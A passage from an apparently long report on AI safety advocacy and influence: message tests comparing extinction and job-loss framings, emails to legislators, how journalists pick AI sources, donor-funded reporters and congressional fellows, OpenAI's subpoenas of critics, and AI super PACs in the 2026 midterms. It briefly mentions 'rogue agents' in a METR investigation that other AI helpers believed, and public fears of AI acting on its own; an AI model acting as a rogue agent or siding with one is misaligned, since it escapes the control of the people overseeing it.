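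This is good evidence against a simple version of the criticism. But people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether such warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The experiments also measured people's views right after they saw a few headlines, rather than after three years of seeing them.

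### Extinction or nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is the wrong opening for winning over the public. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The 1983 film *The Day After* seems to count against this, because it roused Americans about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities, while people today have no comparable memories of an AI takeover.

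An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

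This method forces people to choose, so they can't simply agree with everything. It also guarantees that some theme comes last, even if all six work well. The experiment tested three messages about extinction, which is a small sample of the possible ones. The mental-health theme did badly largely because of one odd sentence about an AI therapist, and a similar flaw could have hurt the extinction theme. The experiment also didn't require anyone to act on their views. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

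Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms and scored their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest. The top score of exactly 100 suggests the scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

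Extinction therefore came last in two experiments in two countries, which is fairly strong evidence about what moves the public but little evidence about what moves legislators. ControlAI has 45 minutes with a politician, while a voter in a message test sees a sentence or a short text. ControlAI's success in Parliament is therefore consistent with the failure of extinction in these tests.

Campaigners who favour focusing on nearer harms often cite the climate movement, which tied long-term warming to immediate problems such as traffic pollution, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. That worked partly because burning less fuel helps with both. Measures for AI's nearer and longer-term harms are less likely to overlap. Retraining programmes might satisfy people worried about jobs without making a loss of control any less likely, and an age limit for chatbots would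 do nothing about AI agents inside a laboratory. A group that recruits on nearer harms has to pick demands that also address its main concern, such as independent testing and incident reports, or its new supporters may leave once their own demands are met.

Public opinion may also have changed since these tests. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly the same share said this about protecting workers. A month earlier, most people told CBS News they were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. The phrase "keep AI under human control" is worth including in the next message test because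 it describes the danger that safety groups care about without requiring people to imagine their own death.

Theusch added that there was nothing he could do about it. Organisers have struggled with that feeling whatever their message. PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, jointly held what PauseAI called the largest protest ever devoted to AI's risks. About 300 people marched, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

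### Emails from constituents

Emailing a legislator takes less effort than marching, and campaign groups can generate emails in large numbers. ControlAI says its online tool has helped Americans send over 195,000 messages urging elected officials to prohibit superintelligence. If all of them went to Congress, its 535 voting members received an average of about 365 each. The number of senders is probably much smaller, since 65,000 people could send 195,000 messages by each writing once to their representative and two senators.

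ControlAI's American page has no estimate of what the messages achieved, but lgonza has estimated their effect in Britain. About a quarter of ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000 people live there, and they have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza credits those emails with five to ten of the campaign's 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Since 48.5% of briefings led to a signature, one briefing produced, on average, about as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails. The comparison is a little unfair to emails, because they cost ControlAI almost nothing and may help persuade a politician to accept a briefing.

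Other British campaigns that got the public to contact politicians had mixed results. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs for its Big Ask campaign, which most MPs backed. The campaign also had the support of more than 100 organisations and a famous musician, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. Greenpeace's Climate Vote produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, and lgonza's assessment describes its direct engagement with Parliament as modest.

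A ready-made email is weak evidence that a voter cares strongly about an issue, because it takes only a minute to send. It shows that the sender is on a mailing list and agrees with a campaign, which the legislator could have guessed from a poll. Someone who writes their own letter, or gives up an evening to question the legislator at a public meeting, is more likely to be one of the few voters who would change their vote over the issue. An overworked office can also easily recognise identical emails and answer them all with one standard reply. Emails sent through ControlAI's tool could be better evidence of determination if the tool asked people to explain in their own words why they were worried, though far fewer people would finish the email.

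## How journalists choose their AI sources

AI safety groups want reporters to quote them because a congressional office can't deal with a story in a national newspaper as easily as it can answer a thousand identical emails with one standard reply. Reporters often have only a few hours to choose whom to quote, and may not have time to find out who knows most.

### Picking a name before the deadline

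A reporter with four hours to write 800 words about a newly announced AI model needs a source who will answer the phone, has a title that readers accept without explanation, and can say something short and clear. Earlier stories are a quick place to look, because another reporter has already found the people in them quotable and another editor has approved the quotations. Working out which of several unknown researchers is right would take much longer.

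Many reporters go straight to the people who build AI. One Canadian journalist asked researchers what better person there was to talk to than the one making it, according to The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*. Developers are better sources on how a system works than on whether it's safe.

It also helps if a source is easy to quote. When Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told a senator "Minus 12 months", a reporter could print the whole answer. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up came with a wide confidence interval, which is harder to fit into a news story than "twice as fast".

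These habits can make one expert famous while an equally good one stays unknown. In a simple model, reporters have quoted two equally knowledgeable scientists once each, and each new reporter chooses between them in proportion to their past quotations. A scientist with three quotations is then three times as likely to be chosen as one with a single quotation. After 100 more stories, there is a slightly better than even chance that one scientist has at least 75 of the new quotations. If reporters chose by coin toss, the chance would be less than one in a million. Real reporters also drop sources who turn out to be wrong, but predictions about what AI will do in 2028 can't be checked yet.

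Press coverage and invitations from legislators reinforce each other. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) points out that reporting in leading newspapers can affect how decision-makers think, and that newsrooms depend on public and private organisations for leads. Committee staff looking for a witness can start with the names in the news, and reporters can later introduce that witness as someone who has testified to the Senate. The British parliament's request for evidence from Jacob Coxon, for example, followed wide coverage of his resignation. Campaigners such as García Martínez also give press articles to the politicians they brief. A politician may therefore see the same expert in a newspaper, a campaigner's briefing and a committee hearing, and mistake this for three separate recommendations.

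### Who gets quoted

Several researchers have counted the people in AI stories. Brennen and Nielsen analysed British coverage in *An Industry-Led Debate*, and Nielsen later summarised the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Vicsek and colleagues studied three American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT's release. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied the *New York Times* after the release.

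| Study | News coverage | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets over eight months, in a 2018 study | 33% of unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities; nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements |
| The Conversation | Canadian mainstream media | Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles |
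| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, July 2021 to June 2022 | Coverage was cautious overall, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools |
| Barakat | A sample of *New York Times* articles, January to March 2024 | 67% of people quoted and 61% of people mentioned worked in commercial technology; 3.5% of people mentioned came from civil society |

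These figures don't show that the industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. The British team counted each source once, whereas Barakat counted the people quoted in a single newspaper in a different country. Barakat's figures also include people the stories were about. One article in the sample covered a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company X against a research group, and a reporter who mentions Musk in such a story isn't treating him as an expert.

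Barakat's analysis of how reporters labelled people may matter more to safety groups. Articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Reporters tended to present people from universities and nonprofits as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. An AI safety group can therefore appear in a story only as an objector in the last few paragraphs.

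Journalists can turn to university researchers as an alternative to company sources, but Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) noted that more and more of these researchers were taking company affiliations, with unclear effects on what they said in public. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, worked at Google until 2023. Only 6% of the AI scholars in the study's sample were women. They received 6.7% of the news mentions, so reporters were not passing over the women in the sample, but they would have had to look outside it for a wider choice of names.

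### From building AI to warning about it

The Canadian figure for Bengio, nearly 500 mentions in 344 articles, is less extreme than it sounds, because it averages about one and a half mentions per article and a mention need not involve an interview. But only a handful of politicians and technology leaders appeared more often than Canada's leading AI scientists. The Canadian researchers objected to their prominence because the coverage contained few critical voices, and they counted Bengio and Hinton among the people promoting AI.

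A later commentary in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, made nearly the opposite complaint. It accused the sector's most prominent leaders of using their position almost solely to preach AI's existential dangers, and of drowning out other people's work. Both complaints were about Bengio and Hinton, whom reporters had kept calling while their message changed.

This is one reason the 2023 extinction statement received so much attention. Two of the signatories were already among the best-known names in AI, so its organisers did not have to persuade reporters to trust new people. A safety group with a small press budget probably gains more by helping a famous scientist explain the danger than by trying to make its own director famous. But the field then depends on a few people it doesn't control.

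None of the counts goes beyond March 2024, so they can't show who dominated the coverage of September 2026. Similar counts would also be a poor guide to it. Coxon had just left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who backed his warning, still worked there. Barakat's method would put Hubinger and Marks in the commercial technology industry category, along with an executive promoting a chatbot. A useful count for 2026 would have to record both what people said and who employed them.

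It would also have to record who started the story. Columbia Journalism Review quoted the media ethicist Subramaniam Vincent as saying that AI coverage tends to follow what companies say the technology will do. That September, the story started with a warning from an employee who had just resigned, but reporters were still following someone from inside a company.

### What safety groups offer reporters

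Safety groups have no products to launch, so they look for other ways to be useful to the press. Evaluators are in the best position because they have new facts. For example, Hjalmar Wijk remarked that METR's AI helpers had often believed the rogue agents. Readers could understand this without technical knowledge, and nobody outside the investigation could have told them.

Campaigners depend more on timing and wording. They time polls for big events, as ControlAI did before the Bletchley Park summit, or offer them to one outlet as an exclusive. Reporters can use García Martínez's phrase "grown, not built" as easily as politicians can. Some groups also use communications firms, but the firm that tried to book Coxon became a news story itself and distracted from his warning.

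It is hard to tell how much coverage this work produces. In the summary of its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI counts its briefings, its British supporters and two debates in the House of Lords. It also says that it helps hundreds of thousands of people understand the risks, but that figure doesn't separate people who read a news story from those who saw an advert or joined a mailing list. Even a full count of articles wouldn't show how many would have appeared without ControlAI's work.

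Video creators can reach the public without waiting for a newsroom's interest. Nick Saraev, who sometimes covers AI on YouTube, wrote on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that he had seen such work make people worry about dangers they had considered science fiction, and that he thought it did so at a low cost per viewer. He gave no figures, and a worried comment under a video is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. Press coverage is valuable to a group because an independent reporter decided its claims were worth printing, and a group that works directly with creators gives that up.

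### Paying for the reporters

Donors who fund AI safety also pay for journalism about AI, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, a major AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of the total. The Future of Life Institute gave about 1%.

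Tarbell's best-known programme trains reporters for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, salaries run from $75,000 to $135,000, and past hosts include CBS News, TIME and *MIT Technology Review*. Applicants do a work test and then interview with Tarbell and newsrooms. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. It appeals to editors with shrinking budgets. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay.

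In October 2026 Tarbell promised newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Tarbell's earlier grants totaled about $400,000 over four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The first two recipients of the new money were connected with the American public broadcaster NPR. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000, and a team covering power and influence received $250,000. Tarbell's priorities include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*), but also AI's transformative potential and its effect on jobs.

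Tarbell gives its reasons on its fundraising page. It argues that few journalists have looked closely at the evidence for AI risks, and that newsrooms will probably miss important stories without help. It wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands society-wide dangers.

Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, which aims to become the definitive source on advanced AI for decision-makers. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states the staff's starting view that AI might soon reshape society and might pose serious risks, so readers can allow for that view. Funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and the publication discloses when it reports on them. It also discloses reporters' romantic and financial conflicts of interest, but not friendships. That seems a real gap, because AI safety is a small field and a reporter may well be friends with a source.

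### The rules and the complaints

Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell doesn't let donors influence its decisions or interfere in the newsrooms it funds. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. These rules are fairly normal for donor-funded journalism. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* sets out similar standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News, which require an outlet to keep full authority over its content. The AP news agency also accepts foundation money and calls its editorial control non-negotiable.

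The best-documented complaint came from OpenAI in autumn 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One group in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately and NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. It was right that readers should have had the disclosure from the start, but this gave them no reason to think the story was false.

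Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of responding to its findings, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving also said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. But some outlets still didn't tell readers about the arrangement. In August 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) named TIME and The Verge among them. The Fox News article stressed that one of Tarbell's backers had invested in Anthropic, which competes with companies the fellows cover.

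The complaint about who becomes a fellow is harder to answer. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology, as the Washington Examiner reported. Yet when it advertised its 2025 fellowship on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, it said that its ideal applicants were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also recommended journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks. On its current page, Tarbell asks only for people interested in covering AI. It may have changed its criteria, or it may have written the earlier advert to suit the forum's readers. Either way, a firewall between donors and stories does not address a preference in how Tarbell chooses fellows.

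Critics have not shown that such a preference changed the coverage. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. But it did not compare them with other reporters' articles, and its examples included deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which many reporters without a fellowship also cover. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, published in November 2026 by the anonymous polemicist amuse on X, alleged that Tarbell picks grant recipients whose plans suit its goals. His evidence was that Tarbell had rejected him and some journalists he knew, which is weak evidence without a count of the others it rejected.

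Tani, Semafor's media editor, gave a more balanced judgement. He thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, and noted that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. He still advised editors to think carefully before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view, at a time when few people trust the media. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow. Tani also asked a leading expert on nonprofit media ethics, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

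One of the strongest endorsements of the fellows has a similar problem. Hobbhahn wrote that Tarbell's reporters had often read the research before they called him, asked critical questions and made fewer errors than more senior journalists. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so a regular source was helping to fund the reporters who quoted him. Tarbell later returned the money because of an unrelated dispute with the website that had handled it. Hobbhahn's praise is specific enough to be useful, and he said he did not mean that the reporters agreed with him.

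The training may affect coverage more than any instruction from a donor could, because it introduces fellows to people they can later quote. Before they start work, fellows hear guest lecturers and attend a week-long summit with speakers and networking events. If many of those speakers come from AI safety organisations, a fellow who needs a quotation within two hours will already have their phone numbers.

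AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), after an earlier deal that included $5 million in cash and $5 million in technology credits. It also bought the technology talk show TBPN, and OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Semafor that the agreement guaranteed editorial independence. Tarbell makes a similar promise, but the newsrooms it supports have their own editors and owners, while OpenAI owns TBPN.

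The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, objects to both Big Tech's grants and "extinction narratives". In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it announced nine fellows who will each get up to $25,000 to investigate AI's present effects. The Center also has a point of view, and its choice of fellows deserves the same scrutiny as Tarbell's.

Someone could test these suspicions by comparing Tarbell fellows with colleagues who cover AI for the same outlets, looking at how often each group quotes organisations that share Tarbell's donors and how many corrections their stories need. If the fellows quote those organisations much more but their stories need no more corrections, editors would have reason to widen the fellows' contacts but not to send them away.

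## Staff placements, donors and election money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the Tarbell Center's reporters, also paid specialists to work inside Congress. It was then called Open Philanthropy, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Lending an expert to Congress

Few congressional offices have an AI specialist, so a nonprofit may offer to pay for one to work there as a fellow. Open Philanthropy advertised such fellowships for 2022 in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The first class had 15 fellows, all working on AI or biosecurity. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded that year, then took over the programme.

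Horizon chooses the fellows, trains them and helps them find a host, which supervises their work. Placements last up to two years, and the programme has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus help with health care.

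A donor-funded fellow is the kind of subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described, except that the fellow works in the office and takes orders from its staff. In a House office with 15 people in Washington, one fellow adds about 7% to the staff, and probably much more to its knowledge of AI. The office can also assign the fellow to work that the donor cares less about.

The donor may still benefit after the placement ends. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time.

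### Politico's report on Horizon

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. All three senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

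Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests, or draft laws from which their funders could gain. Open Philanthropy had said on a web page that fellows would do that kind of work, including "drafting legislation". Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet its requirements.

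Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said its 2017 grant was for safety work and that it received no shares in return. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller developers, though other experts disputed this.

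The accusation that fellows were serving AI companies' commercial interests looks weak. Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Politico identified no clause that a fellow had written to suit a donor, although Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

More plausibly, Open Philanthropy was paying for people who shared its worries. In August 2022 it wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document does not prove that anyone screened applicants. But like Tarbell's early advert for reporters, it suggests who the funder hoped would apply.

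Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $12 million in gifts for 2023, the year Horizon called itself independent, and 99% of that came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The database may miss some donors, but Horizon clearly depended on the couple's money that year.

Both Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations pay for fellows too. TechCongress places technologists, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, with many scientific societies as sponsors. Those societies represent fields as different as physics and psychology and are unlikely to want the same AI bill, whereas Horizon's main funder had definite views on AI. In late 2023 AAAS also began placing AI fellows in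 Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, all of which had a direct commercial interest in the rules. Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to the donor directory fundsforNGOs.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. Much of this was already public, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's website. A senator would also need to know who originally provided the money, whether the fellow owns shares in an AI company and which bills the fellow works on. The senator could then give a former OpenAI employee other work while the office drafts a licensing bill. Other senators need the same information because they may vote on the bill without meeting the fellow who helped write it.

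### One donor, several voices

Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million in 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. It also gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several other well-funded groups had recently appeared, most with links to effective altruism.

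In September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott and Georgetown's Dewey Murdick testified at a Senate hearing about long-term risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney may not have known that the two witnesses' employers shared a major funder, which also paid for fellows in several of his colleagues' offices.

RAND and the Georgetown center say funders have no control over their conclusions, and some Georgetown researchers stress AI's present harms. But a donor can influence a debate without controlling anyone, by paying people who already agree with it to spend more time on the subject. A fellow, a witness and a campaigner who all depend on one donor are therefore not independent of one another. A senator could spot this if witnesses named their largest donors in their written statements.

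Alstott had also sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. In an email to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, he wrote that the proposal wasn't a RAND report and asked them to keep it and its authorship off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished. A senator who later saw one of its ideas in a draft bill might not know where it came from, although the staffers did.

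### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

Donors also influence what legislators hear when donors stop funding a group. The Center for AI Policy never had more than ten full-time employees and depended on a few AI safety donors. In 2025 those donors declined to keep funding it. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for money and warned that closing would damage the relationships the Center had spent two years building with congressional offices. The Center closed that year.

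Staff blamed a bias towards research. They estimated that the field employed about three AI governance researchers for every advocate, though one employee thought five was more realistic. By that employee's count, advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, and more than ten programmes trained researchers while none trained people to go directly into advocacy. Green-Lowe guessed that the average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, even an excellent policy paper will achieve little unless somebody explains it to staffers.

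The ratio doesn't show that the balance between researchers and advocates is wrong. Before Congress could require audits of advanced models, as the Center wanted, someone had to work out how to audit one. Donors need to know whether one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher, but the same employee admitted that nobody really knew what the Center had achieved.

Funders had reason to be cautious, because bad advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a law that locks in bad rules, whereas a bad research project mostly wastes money. Some also feared that a weak group would take up staffers' time that could have gone to a better one. The Center had hired too fast and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding members had left early. People who knew the funders said these problems had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the employee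 who had blamed the funders later gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes.

The Center's tax status made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4) organisation, so donors could not deduct their gifts, and many foundations could not easily support it. It was still waiting for the IRS to approve a charitable sister organisation when it ran out of money.

Donors rarely explain in public why they turn a group down, partly because criticism makes enemies in a small field. So staffers who had met with the Center every quarter couldn't tell whether the donors doubted its facts, its management or its tactics. If donors published even a short reason, those staffers would know whether to keep using the Center's advice.

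### Lobbyists

In 2024 four technology companies had 299 federal lobbyists between them, or about 30 for every person the Center employed at its largest. Those lobbyists also worked on taxes, competition law and other issues, so the gap on AI alone was smaller, though probably still very large.

A larger staff can visit more offices and follow more bills, but it isn't clear how much it persuades anyone. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others against strict AI rules. It quoted Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier. Lieu now said that fear of these models was not enough to justify a law and that he needed to know what harm Congress would be preventing. Industry lobbyists may have encouraged his doubts, but an evaluator with a handful of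 staff could try to provide the evidence he was asking for.

Federal filings list companies' lobbyists and the subjects they work on, so a legislator can learn more about Meta's lobbyists than about the donors who fund a fellow in a nearby office.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI also suspected its critics of having hidden donors, and it used subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to find out. It sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

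OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, which had three full-time employees, and to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, the transparency bill that California's governor signed a month later. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using its court case with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and OpenAI did not respond.

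OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and had not fully disclosed who funded it. He said it was reasonable to ask whether one of OpenAI's competitors was behind the group. Subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said delivery by a sheriff's deputy was normal too. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards. Calvin thought those comments could have gutted the bill. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice.

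Kwon's question about Encode's funding was fair, because Encode had filed a brief in the case. But it's much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk was paying him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

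The subpoenas harmed even groups that handed over nothing. Insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after reading about the case, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Staffers may also be less willing to send a nonprofit a draft bill if a company's lawyers might later demand the emails.

Encode and the Midas Project could have answered Kwon's legitimate question, and given legislators the same information, by publishing a list of their major donors. A nonprofit that does this before anyone asks gives a company less excuse to demand its correspondence.

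### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Congress later passed a major cryptocurrency bill. In August 2025, AI investors and executives started Leading the Future, a super PAC modeled on Fairshake. Its largest donors included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

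A rival network, Public First, followed within months. It is run by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its sister nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The two networks disagree less than their adverts suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explained that both support some safeguards, especially for children. They mainly disagree about preemption, in which federal law would override state laws on AI. Leading the Future wants a single national standard. Public First has fought attempts to impose one, though Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

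| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale, Perplexity | Dario Amodei and other named individuals; anonymous donors through Public First Action |
| New York's 12th district | About $8 million against Alex Bores | $13–15 million for Bores |
| Total spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
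| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided when reporters counted | 10 of 17 |

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future opposed him and no other candidate, apparently to warn others. Safety donors responded, and committees supporting him spent more than $19 million, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher by about four points.

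Neither side has a good case that its money decided the result. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so at least part of Bores's gain probably came from weaker candidates' chances falling. Some people concluded from Bores's rise that the attacks had made him famous.

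The race showed legislators that an AI safety champion can attract millions of dollars in attack adverts, and that safety donors would spend twice as much to defend one. Lasher promised to support a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would take instructions from neither, treating the safety side as one of the two.

### The November results

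Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future had a higher success rate (85% against 59%), but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* pointed out that it had backed many candidates in safe seats. A committee that backs favourites will win most of its races even if its spending has no effect.

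Both networks largely avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance experts told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future said its money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy. Both explanations could be true. The industry's one big gamble in the autumn was backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

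*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Democrats did very well across the country and that many had campaigned against data centres and technology companies. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, so its record depends partly on its candidates' party. Carson therefore went too far in calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

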